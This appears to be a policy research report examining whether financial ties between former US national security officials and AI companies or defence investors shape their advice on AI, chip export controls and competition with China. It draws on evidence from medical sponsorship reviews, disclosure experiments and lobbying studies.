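On 2 December 2025 Chhabra testified before a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee. In his written statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he described AI as a race that is America's "to lose". He wrote of "powerful AI" instead of AGI, and predicted that companies would build it before the end of Trump's term.

Chhabra thought China had the advantage in electricity, science graduates and factories. In 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times the American increase. Like Pottinger and Buchanan, he thought its great weakness was a shortage of advanced chips. He made four main requests:

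1. Keep strict controls on AI chips and refuse to sell China anything in the class of Nvidia's H200.
2. Close the gaps in American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment.
3. Stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by using American models and computing power remotely.
4. Agree with allies on voluntary standards for "trusted AI", under which developers would test models before release and publish the results.

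Anthropic had long supported the first request, and the third would extend its policy to its competitors. In September 2025 the company had stopped serving businesses anywhere whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted countries. Chhabra told senators that this put national security ahead of near-term profit, and that he knew of no other frontier laboratory that had done the same. Anthropic gave up revenue with that decision, but asking Congress to extend it required no further sacrifice, because only its competitors still had such revenue to lose. A wider ban would also hinder distillation, which Chhabra described as freeloading on American laboratories.

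The trusted AI standards would place little burden on Anthropic. Chhabra said that most big American developers already publish the details the standards call for, while the leading Chinese ones do not. He said a "natural outcome" would be for allied countries to prefer American models.

He also urged the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use the best systems from all the American laboratories, including Anthropic. The company later put some of that business at risk by refusing to let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the White House designated it a supply-chain risk because of this refusal, according to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026). The refusal is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic means what it says about surveillance and weapons, but it does not show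 why the company wants chip controls.

Chhabra supported chip controls before Anthropic hired him, since he had run the policy. The origin of the third request is less clear. No earlier statement of it by Chhabra has turned up, but Anthropic adopted its rule after hiring him, so he may have brought the idea to the company.

He also told senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to protect America's lead. This was unusual criticism from the man who had coordinated its technology strategy on China. He may have been sincere, since he added that allied controls had come too late to prevent China from stockpiling equipment, and Buchanan also says he wanted to go further. But the criticism suited an employer that was trying to repair its relations with the Trump White House. The Washington Examiner obtained the testimony in advance and put Biden's shortcomings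 in the headline of its article, *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. The sentence criticising Biden begins "we believe", so a senator could not have told whether it was the former official's judgement or the company's.

If the testimony was meant to stop the H200 sales, it failed. Within two weeks, Trump had decided to allow them.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025) reported that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that policymakers were underestimating the dangers of AI. In the usual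 version of this theory, frightened lawmakers pass rules that a big laboratory can afford to follow but a start-up cannot.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei answered that AI should be "a matter of policy over politics".

Bloomberg thought that Anthropic's support for SB 53, the California transparency law, had provoked Sacks. But that law applies to frontier developers, so it burdens Anthropic and its largest competitors far more than start-ups. The charge fits Chhabra's testimony better, because he raised fears about China and wanted rules that would deny chips and customers to Anthropic's Chinese competitors. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's 2026 policy paper on China, saying that the company treated its own interests as "synonymous with the national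 interest".

A company can profit from a well-founded fear, so it is more useful to ask whether Chhabra is right about the urgency. On the podcast he estimated that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and said the lead would be about 18 months without distillation. Sasha Baker put the current lead at around six months. Chhabra argued that even a lead of that size matters a great deal in cyberwarfare.

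Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of technology and great-power competition, disputes Chhabra's reasoning in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they took far longer than weeks or months to spread through armies and economies. Electricity, for example, changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of a few months is worth much less than Chhabra thinks. Ding allows that AI could be an exception, especially if it begins to speed up its own improvement. The laboratories expect that to happen, and the dispute depends largely on whether they are right.

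### James Baker and self-improving AI

James Baker leads Anthropic's analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China. From 2015 he ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office founded in 1973 to study how long-term trends would change war. The Trump administration closed the office in March 2025 and reopened a smaller version that October.

When the company announced his appointment, he told Defense One that the country had "a tight time window to adapt" and was not thinking enough about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves far faster than their makers expected. He thought the greatest risk was that current institutions would not last, and called this a problem of several decades.

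Talk like this can help Anthropic by making its technology sound very important. But Baker did not ask for spending, contracts or export controls, so his remarks have much less commercial value than Chhabra's.

He was also interested in AI before Anthropic existed. A 2016 study by his office described a "Cambrian explosion" in robotics and AI that would make war cheaper and faster and reduce the advantage of costly weapons such as $90 million jets. Much of that forecast has since come true with drones in Ukraine. By Defense One's account, the study was about weapons, so it does not show whether he was already worried about self-improving AI.

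We found no article or testimony by Baker since the appointment. He is working on a book, *The Fitness of Nations*, in which he will judge the health of countries by more than 100 criteria, including innovation and military power. His Hoover Institution biography lists a top secret clearance, so readers may assume that he knows more than he can disclose.

### Driscoll's two months between the Army and OpenAI

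Driscoll left the Army in September 2026 after 18 months as its secretary. He had reportedly clashed with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, over promotions and the scale of modernisation. On 2 November OpenAI announced that he would take a new post advising its leaders and outside partners on the use of AI in national security, especially by American allies. He will also help OpenAI's staff understand what military and intelligence organisations need.

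In his statement, Driscoll said that AI would help people in national security by "cutting through paperwork" and getting them answers faster. He also said their needs were changing faster than at any time in fifty years (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*). He was describing his new employer's product, and did not mention AGI or a race with China in these remarks. The speed of his move to OpenAI matters more here than anything he has written.

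Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University's business school, thought former Army Secretary Driscoll's job at OpenAI could raise conflict-of-interest concerns, according to *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026). Lee said OpenAI was hiring prominent officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with government agencies. Driscoll did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Altman presented the appointment as a chance to work with other countries to "spread the adoption of democratic AI".

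The concern has some basis in Driscoll's record. As secretary he promoted buying commercial software instead of custom military systems, and he now works for OpenAI, which sells commercial software. There is no evidence that he was negotiating with the company while in office, but neither side has published the date of their first conversation. Even if he was, the software policy was probably too broad for the conflict-of-interest statute to cover.

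The cooling-off rule bars Driscoll from representing OpenAI before his old department for at least a year, but he can still tell his new colleagues what the Army wants, which resembles part of the job OpenAI described. For now, his contacts may be less useful than a former official's usually are, because he and Hegseth got on badly.

### Hiring people who understand espionage

The laboratories have good reason to recruit from the security agencies, because foreign governments are trying to steal from them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times investigation into the laboratories' response. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years in charge of corporate security and closed off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited intelligence specialists to watch for threats among its staff. It told investors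 that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. OpenAI said it treated the protection of its technology and people "as a matter of national importance".

Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board fits this argument well. Chhabra, Baker and Driscoll are weaker examples because none of them was hired mainly to catch spies. People who do that work seldom testify to Congress or write about China.

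Chhabra gives a better defence of hiring policy experts, which is that officials need warning of what is coming. Someone who has worked in the White House knows which officials to warn and what they can do. The government could learn some of this itself by employing more technical experts, as both Chhabra and Sasha Baker recommended on the podcast. That advice is mildly against their employers' interests, because such experts would rely less on the companies' word and might be recruited from the companies' staff.

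### Former officials in venture capital

Other officials have joined funds that invest in defence start-ups. In December 2023 The New York Times identified at least 50 former Pentagon and national security officials working in defence-related venture capital or private equity, most of whom had left government in the previous five years. ArnoldIT's *Remember Ike and the MIC* (2024) quotes the passage. The article's opening, reproduced in Slashdot's *New Spin on a Revolving Door*, says these firms were pressing the government to give more money to defence start-ups.

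Texas Standard, a public radio programme, said such jobs are attractive because an investor can bet on several technologies that the government might buy. Shield Capital's *The Pentagon Road to Venture Capital* (2023), a post on the firm's own news page, links to the Times's list of names.

In *From D.C. to VC*, Eliet-Doillet (2025) found more than 400 former US officials who had moved into active roles at venture capital firms. This is eight times the count from two years earlier, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because she included officials from all kinds of agencies and at every level of seniority, as well as funds unrelated to defence.

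Eliet-Doillet also estimated that start-ups with a former official as lead investor, or as an investor's representative on the board, won about $1 million more in federal awards over five years. The average in her sample was $0.26 million. Good start-ups might attract former officials, so to isolate the effect of the hires she used the 2019 government shutdown, which pushed skilled people out of some agencies more than others.

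She found little sign that awards rose before an official arrived, which counts against the suspicion that funds hired officials to repay past favours. She concluded that funds mostly hired them for their expertise. But contacts mattered too. Start-ups won almost nothing from the official's former office until the one-year cooling-off period ended, while other parts of the department made awards throughout.

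Her figures show that former officials who invest have a financial reason to want the government to buy more from start-ups. Because the figures cover only contracts, they cannot show whether investing changes what those officials write. One of her examples is Nick Sinai, a deputy chief technology officer under President Obama, who became an adviser to the investment firm Insight Partners. He sat on the boards of three start-ups that together won $62 million in government contracts.

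Eliet-Doillet does not mention any writing by Sinai on war. Schmidt is still the best-documented case of a former official who both owns defence start-ups and publishes on AI and war. He mainly argues that the Pentagon should buy cheap weapons from new companies. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* argues that this probably would not save money. The armed services, large contractors and members of Congress all protect existing programmes, so the government would probably pay for the new weapons on top of the old ones. Investors in the start-ups would profit whether or not the government saved money.

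### Whether a named employer misleads readers less

The New York Times did not name the AI companies Buchanan advised, but Chhabra's statement to the Senate hearing lists his job at Anthropic first, ahead of a visiting fellowship at the Hoover Institution. The statement's opening paragraphs describe Anthropic's products and value.

Eleven weeks later, on 17 February 2026, Chhabra testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission about India's place in the competition with China. The agenda, *India, China, and the Balance of Power in the Indo-Pacific* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026), lists only his Hoover post. His statement, *Testimony of Tarun Chhabra* (Chhabra, 2026), also lists only that post on its first page and never mentions Anthropic.

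Most of that testimony was about nuclear reactors, jet engines, medicines and trade. Chhabra was a natural witness because he had helped launch a technology partnership with India while in government. But he also proposed a trusted AI framework that would "gate off" AI vendors under Chinese control from any market that adopted it. He wanted American and Indian companies to become the default providers of AI services across the developing world, which would obviously benefit Anthropic. He wrote that security barriers against Chinese technology work like "an extremely prohibitive tariff", and that the United States and India could use them to create a shared market of nearly 1.8 billion people.

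The commission's biography of Chhabra, *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026), gives his Anthropic job in the first sentence, so he does not seem to have hidden it. However, few people read a separate biography. Patel's news report on the hearing, *Experts at Capitol Hill Hearing Underscore India’s Importance in Staying Ahead* (2026), identified him by his Hoover fellowship and his time in government.

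Former officials who are openly employed by a company therefore mislead readers less than those with vague advisory roles, as long as they publish under that job title. Many have several titles to choose from. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Jim Baker* names Anthropic in its second sentence, but Baker could sign his next article with his post at the council, at Hoover or at the RAND Corporation. Anthropic also has an 11-member advisory council on national security, which *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*, in Tom's Hardware, described as a way to win government business. Its members include the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, who could both publish under their old titles.

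An investor's financial interests are harder for readers to judge than an employee's. "Partner at a venture capital firm" is an open and accurate description, but readers cannot tell from it which start-ups the firm has invested in or whether they make the weapons the author recommends.

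## What research shows about whether financial ties change advice

When a former official takes a company's money and then writes what suits the company, the money may have changed the advice, or the company may have picked someone who already agreed with it. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in medicine, and more recently in lobbying, social media research and AI policy. No known experiment has tested former officials who write about AGI, so most of the evidence comes from other fields, and some of it applies to them much better than the rest.

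### Four ways a tie and an opinion can go together

| Mechanism | What happens | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Companies hire and fund people who already agree with them | The author held the same view before the tie and keeps it afterwards |
| Motivated reasoning | The author comes to believe what pays | The author's views move towards the company's interest once the tie begins, in private as well as in public |
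| Self-censorship | The author softens criticism to keep access or fees | The author criticises the company in private but not in public, or starts criticising it when the tie ends |
| Absorption | The author picks up colleagues' assumptions | Unpaid colleagues shift in the same way, even on questions where the company has no money at stake |

In an interview for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer said that industry organisations can back people who sincerely hold beliefs that suit the industry, instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Other interviewees said that companies can promote academics who share their views by putting them on advisory boards, endowing professorships or paying for time off teaching.

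Selective hiring can distort a debate even if every participant is honest. Suppose ten experts favour chip controls and ten oppose them, and the laboratories hire only supporters. The supporters then have better information, more staff and more invitations to speak, so readers hear from them more often.

What someone wrote before they had a financial tie can't show how their advice changed afterwards. For example, readers can't tell from Buchanan's 2020 article on computing power whether he would now argue the case less strongly, or mention more objections, if he had no clients. Self-censorship is the hardest mechanism to detect because it leaves no trace in the text.

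The ideal test would be to assign financial ties at random and see whose advice changed. Companies do not choose board members at random, so researchers compare large numbers of people with and without ties, study sudden changes that nobody chose, or create artificial conflicts of interest in a laboratory.

### Drug trials and medical opinion pieces

Medicine has a great deal of evidence on this question because most trial reports declare who paid. Researchers can divide trials by funder and compare the outcomes, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies, combined 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials.

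The reviewers found that company-sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as other studies to reach conclusions favourable to the sponsor's product (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.27 times as likely to find that the treatment worked.

Companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed, which could explain part of this gap. Poor methods do not seem to explain it. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on standard measures of quality, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment).

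The review's most useful finding for judging essays is that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of unsponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). An effective drug could explain favourable results but not conclusions that depart from them, so some authors presumably wrote more favourably than their data justified.

The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* supports the same conclusion. Among the most cited industry-sponsored trials of those years, the results favoured the sponsor in 92.1 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80.1 percent of those with mixed funding. Both groups had company money, so the figures do not show how independent trials would have turned out.

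A former official's essay presents conclusions without trial results to check them against. Nobody can run a trial comparing what happens when the United States sells advanced chips to China with what happens when it withholds them. The author therefore has more room to favour a client than a drug researcher does, and critics cannot measure the bias. The sponsor's interest is also less clear. A favourable drug trial helps the company that makes the drug, whereas chip controls help some AI companies and hurt others, sometimes within the same investor's portfolio.

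Medical opinion pieces are a closer match. The 2020 Cochrane review *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* covered 21 studies of documents that recommend treatments. Across 284 opinion pieces, authors with financial conflicts made favourable recommendations 2.62 times as often as authors without them. This was the largest effect in the review but also the least precise, with a confidence interval of 0.91 to 7.55, so the true effect could be nil or very large. When the reviewers pooled opinion pieces with guidelines, committee reports and literature reviews, the ratio was 1.26, with a narrower interval of 1.09 to 1.44.

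These data are too thin to establish that money matters most in opinion pieces, though that would make sense because such pieces leave the most to the author's judgement. The reviewers also warned that 15 of the 21 studies may have compared unlike documents, such as recommendations about different drugs for different patients. Selection is a problem here too, since a drug's maker has an obvious reason to hire a doctor who is already enthusiastic about the drug as a consultant.

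The same review also covered interests other than money. In one study of 12 guidelines, panels that included radiologists recommended routine breast cancer screening 2.10 times as often as panels without them, though the confidence interval again included no effect. National security officials may have a similar professional bias. Someone who spent years in government working on threats from China may see AI as a contest with China whether or not an AI laboratory pays him. Several of the former officials in these cases were also defending policies they had written.

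The Cochrane reviewers advised readers to rely mainly on authors without financial conflicts. That advice is harder to follow on AI. An executive at an American advocacy group told Wei and colleagues that most credible leaders on AI policy either have links to industry or would look for a job there after leaving government.

### Experiments on disclosing a conflict

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of selection because the experimenter decides who has a conflict. The best known are by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, later summarised how they worked:

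1. Volunteers acting as "estimators" guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses.
2. "Advisers", who had better information about the jar, sent each estimator a suggested value.
3. Some advisers earned whatever their estimator earned. Others had a conflict of interest, because they earned money only if the estimator guessed too high.
4. Some estimators with a conflicted adviser received a handwritten note that disclosed the conflict. The others did not know about it.

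Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for this, so advisers earned more and estimators earned less when the conflict was disclosed. A second experiment, in which volunteers guessed the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh, had similar results.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. Many advisers did this, though a smaller group became more careful. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead people they have warned. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger, because volunteers judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical if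 the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

Disclosure can also pressure listeners to follow advice. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues described, volunteers chose between two rolls of a die for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the volunteer chose the worse roll. When these advisers recommended it, 52 percent of volunteers followed the advice if the adviser kept quiet about this interest, and 81 percent did if the adviser disclosed it. Volunteers trusted the advice less after disclosure, but they did not want to seem to accuse the adviser of corruption.

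This pressure eased when people chose in private or had time to think. Magazine readers have both privacy and time, so the result has little bearing on published essays. It is more relevant when a former boss tells a serving official in person that he now advises an AI lab.

In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback on past advice, when they could punish bad advisers, or when advisers followed a strong professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. The advisers often knew the right answer to within a narrow range, so bad advice was plainly a lie. Real advisers usually face uncertain questions and can sincerely believe the answer that earns them money.

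Cain is defending his own findings here, but his reply applies well to essays on AGI. An experimenter can count the coins in a jar, and readers will eventually be able to check a forecast that AI will outperform Nobel laureates by 2027. But they can't check a claim that the country would have been in danger without a particular policy. An author who is wrong about such a claim may never find out, and readers won't be able to tell whether the error came from bias or bad luck.

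Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Former officials compete for readers' attention, but readers seldom have a record of the officials' past advice to compare.

These experiments are a poor guide to how much an author exaggerates. The advisers were volunteers whose pay depended directly on one number, while a professor who writes for Foreign Affairs has editors, colleagues and a reputation to protect. Nothing suggests that Schmidt or Buchanan made stronger claims because the magazine disclosed their ties. The experiments are more informative about readers, who probably make too little allowance for a tie even when it is disclosed.

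These findings don't justify hiding ties. Loewenstein and colleagues wrote that people deserve accurate information, and worried mainly that disclosure would replace stronger measures. They also found one case in which disclosure helped: people gave conflicted advice less weight when they received unconflicted advice at the same time, if both were clearly labeled and the conflicted advice was obviously biased. An editor could partly recreate these conditions by printing an essay by someone with a tie beside a reply from someone without one.

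### The price of access

Research on lobbying shows that clients pay for connections as well as expertise. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for more senior senators.

The timing makes this unusually strong evidence. A lobbyist knows as much about tax law the day after a senator leaves office as the day before, so a sudden loss of income is very unlikely to reflect a loss of expertise. Eliet-Doillet's findings on start-ups and the cooling-off period support the same conclusion.

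The 24 percent figure comes from congressional staff who became lobbyists. It should not be applied to former national security advisers, who may be selling forecasts of what the next administration will do. But people in either group have a reason not to offend officials or executives if their income depends partly on good relations with them. Lobbying revenue can't show whether anyone kept quiet.

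A 2008 New York Times investigation reported that the Pentagon had courted retired officers who worked as military analysts on television, and that many of them had ties to defence contractors that viewers did not know about. Some analysts admitted that they had kept doubts to themselves because they feared losing access. Their admissions are rare direct evidence of self-censorship.

The parallel with AI is imperfect. Those officers wanted to keep their access to the Pentagon, and much of their commentary defended a war the government was fighting. Sullivan and Pottinger attacked the sitting president's decision to sell chips to China, so they were clearly not protecting their access to his administration. If they held anything back, it was more likely criticism of clients or of people who might hire them next.

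### Who gets funding and who gets heard

Funding can shape a debate by affecting whose work reaches the public. In 2023 the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, found that major American media covering arms for Ukraine quoted think tanks with defence industry funding far more often than others. This does not show that the funding changed what the experts said, and size may explain some of the difference, since large think tanks attract both donors and reporters.

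Coverage of AI has a similar imbalance. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,000 media articles in which journalists quoted corporate figures far more than anyone else. No civil society voice was among the 25 most quoted people and organisations. In another study it cites, 67 percent of the quotations in New York Times coverage of AI came from representatives of technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. Such counts may not include the former officials in this report as industry voices, because if a reporter describes someone only as a "former national security adviser", a coder has no reason to classify him as industry.

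Social media research offers better evidence on selection. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals for *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They searched public records for recent funding, employment or collaboration that linked the authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49 percent of the papers, but a reader could have identified an industry link in only 20 percent. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties that the journals' rules covered.

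Most researchers in the sample had no tie. Companies worked with a small group of them for years, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of the total years of support. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention from other scholars, the press and policymakers.

The papers with company ties clustered around why people share misinformation, and few of them studied how the platforms themselves work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not prove that company money caused this pattern, but one would expect it if companies supported researchers whose questions suited them, which would not require any researcher to change a conclusion.

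Former officials could differ from other authors in the same way. An author with a tie to an AI laboratory might be right in everything he writes about China and chips, yet seldom write about legal liability for harm caused by AI products. A reader could detect this only by comparing the subjects that different authors choose, not by checking each claim for accuracy.

### Industry influence on AI policy

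Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss, as an important channel of industry influence. Ten named influence through academia, and seven named the media.

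Interviewees said that company representatives set the agenda partly by regularly telling policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States could win an "AI arms race" with China. The experts disagreed about whether the revolving door was already a serious problem in AI. Most did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had.

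A small set of interviews can identify channels of influence but cannot measure them, and the AI industry has grown enormously since early 2024. The interview passage most relevant to judging former officials is about cryptocurrency. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing at which former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company, and a listener without their expertise would have struggled to tell the two apart.

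The companies also publicly describe AI development as a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes their responses to the government's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a "global AI competition". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that people in the West increasingly use the race narrative to justify policies that favour AI companies over the rest of society, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

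But a former official who uses race framing may have absorbed it in government rather than from a company. The same work quotes journalists who wrote that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials "came back to China", whatever those officials said in public. Someone who spent four years among colleagues who thought this way could easily leave office with the same view and then find that companies wanted to hire people who held it.

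### The missing study of race framing

The obvious way to test the link is to classify a large sample of AI commentary by whether it frames AI development as a race, then compare authors with and without company ties. No such study has turned up, but two projects from 2026 each did part of this work.

Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles for signs that industry was shaping regulation to serve its own interests, and for arguments used to justify this. They found such arguments in 49 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and then appeals to the national interest, including talk of "the AI race". But they did not sort these appeals by the affiliation of the people who made them, and they excluded opinion pieces, where most former officials publish.

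Their experience also shows how hard this kind of coding is. Two people read each article independently, and they identified exactly the same mechanisms of influence in only 21 of the 100. In 35 articles their lists had nothing in common. They settled the differences by discussion, but another team might not reach the same answers.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, sorted 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information by the commenter's affiliation, and counted the sources each comment cited. After adjusting for comment length, they found that businesses offered less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least through public comments. The study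 did not code whether comments described AI development as a race, so it does not show whether businesses appeal to competition with China more than others do.

Earlier work gives reason for caution about attributing every difference between authors to money. Researchers compared congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two main parties and found that only 5 percent of the scientific papers cited by either side were cited by both. Political loyalty can evidently lead people to use very different evidence even when they have no corporate client.

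A proper study of former officials would remove the names from their essays and testimony so that coders did not know who had a tie. It would compare each author's writing before and after the tie began, and compare any change with the writing of people who had held similar posts but took no company money. Coders would need to record omissions as well as claims, or the study would miss self-censorship. There may be too few such authors to detect anything but a large effect. Secret client lists would also put some authors with ties in the comparison group, making the two groups look more alike than they are.

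## The cases compared with each other and with authors who have no known tie

The table covers eight texts or sets of remarks by former officials with documented ties. It omits James Baker and Dan Driscoll, who are not known to have published anything on AI and national security since joining a laboratory.

| Author and text | Tie at the time | What readers were told | Main recommendation | Who gains | Strongest evidence against bias |
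|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, AI commission report, 2021 | Alphabet shares; his venture firm's stakes in defence AI | Only his post at Schmidt Futures | Far more federal money for AI | Defence start-ups, cloud companies, universities | He was urging AI on the Pentagon three years before his firm backed Rebellion |
| Schmidt with Milley, essay, 2024 | Founder of a drone company | He was a "longtime investor" in defence technology | Buy cheap drones from new suppliers | Drone start-ups, including his own | His trips to Ukraine seem to have changed his mind before he started the company |
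| Nakasone, talks and interviews, 2024–26 | OpenAI director | Reporters usually named OpenAI; an account of his congressional briefing did not | Keep America's lead in AI; strengthen cyberdefence | OpenAI and other sellers of AI and security | He played down Chinese election meddling |
| Hurd, Politico essay, 2024 | Had left OpenAI's board in 2023 | OpenAI was in the headline | Permits for powerful AI; payment for creators | The public and creators | Paying creators would cost OpenAI money |
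| Pottinger with Amodei, article, 2025 | Co-author runs Anthropic; own consultancy has secret clients | Amodei's job, but not the consultancy | Tighter chip controls | American laboratories | He took a hard line on China before Anthropic existed |
| Buchanan and Collins, essay, 2025 | Buchanan advises Anthropic | Named in the essay, not in the author note | Power, visas, security help, government purchases | Laboratories, cloud and power companies | His 2020 article on computing power predates Anthropic |
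| Sullivan, two essays, 2026 | Consultant to D.E. Shaw | Nothing | Keep chip controls; fund research and industry | Laboratories and manufacturers | He attacked chip sales that would help one of his client's largest holdings |
| Chhabra, Senate testimony, 2025 | Anthropic employee | Anthropic came first in his statement | Tighter chip controls; no Chinese access to American models | Anthropic and its American rivals | He had run the chip policy in government |

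Readers learned most about the authors with a formal post at a laboratory and least about the investors and consultants, whose interests are also the hardest to trace. Most of the evidence in the last column shows only that the author held the view before the tie began. The tie could still have influenced the author's tone or emphasis later.

Pottinger, Buchanan, Sullivan and Chhabra all wanted to keep or tighten the chip controls. Three of them had some link to Anthropic, which takes the same position. But all four had worked on China at the National Security Council, so they may have formed their views there. Separating the influence of the company ties from that of the government work requires a comparison with former officials who did similar work and have no tie to an AI company.

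### Authors with no known tie to an AI company

Colin Kahl is the closest match. As the Pentagon's under secretary for policy from 2021 to 2023, he oversaw a defence strategy that focused on China. He has changed his mind about the AI race since then. In Foreign Affairs' *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, written around the time Trump returned to office, Kahl warned that the United States had "no time to spare" in drawing up a global AI strategy. By July 2025 he thought that a simple sprint to AGI was the wrong picture. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counted five races with China:

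- to innovate;
- to bring AI into national security agencies;
- to spread it through the economy;
- to supply the world's AI infrastructure;
- a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should avoid.

Kahl went further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026), which rejects the idea of a single finish line and a single winner. He expected American companies to lead in the most advanced AI services, while China gained ground in cheaper systems and in AI for factories and machines. He thought Trump's decision to sell China advanced chips had made this outcome more likely.

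Kahl has no known client among laboratories or chipmakers. If he had been advising one, critics might have blamed that client for so large a change in his views, but former officials also change their views because of events or because they have thought about a subject for longer.

Kahl and Mitre asked the government for much the same things as Buchanan and Collins did a few months later. They wanted laboratories to have enough computing power, talent and energy. They also wanted strict export controls, better protection against spies, and a partnership in which companies and the government would jointly develop national security tools. A former official can evidently make most of the same requests as a laboratory without being paid by it. This is the best evidence in the comparison that a background in government explains much of what the authors with ties recommend.

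Kahl and Mitre gave more space to workers. They called for massive investment in retraining, new labour laws and stronger unemployment benefits, while Buchanan and Collins said only that the government might have to pay for retraining if AI automated a large share of work.

Kahl also has outside interests. Brookings' *Colin Kahl* lists him as a senior adviser to Macro Advisory Partners, the London consultancy where Sullivan once held a position. It doesn't list the firm's clients or the date he joined. The clients could include an AI company, as could those of Pottinger's firm.

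Jon Rosenwasser, a former chief financial officer of the US intelligence community, rejects the race more firmly. He appears to have written The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* with Alvin Graylin, a technologist, in 2026. The article defines AGI as the ability to replace human cognitive labour and denies that any single threshold in AI gives a country a lasting advantage. It puts the American lead at only two to three months despite export controls. It prefers Cold War arms control to the Manhattan Project as a precedent. It proposes public spending too, but much of the money would go to displaced workers through programmes modelled on the GI Bill, which helped American veterans after the Second World War.

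Even so, Rosenwasser and Graylin want the armed forces to adopt AI faster. They argue that the advantage in war may go to whichever country can field AI systems soonest, and complain that the US military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model. Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon would welcome quicker certification.

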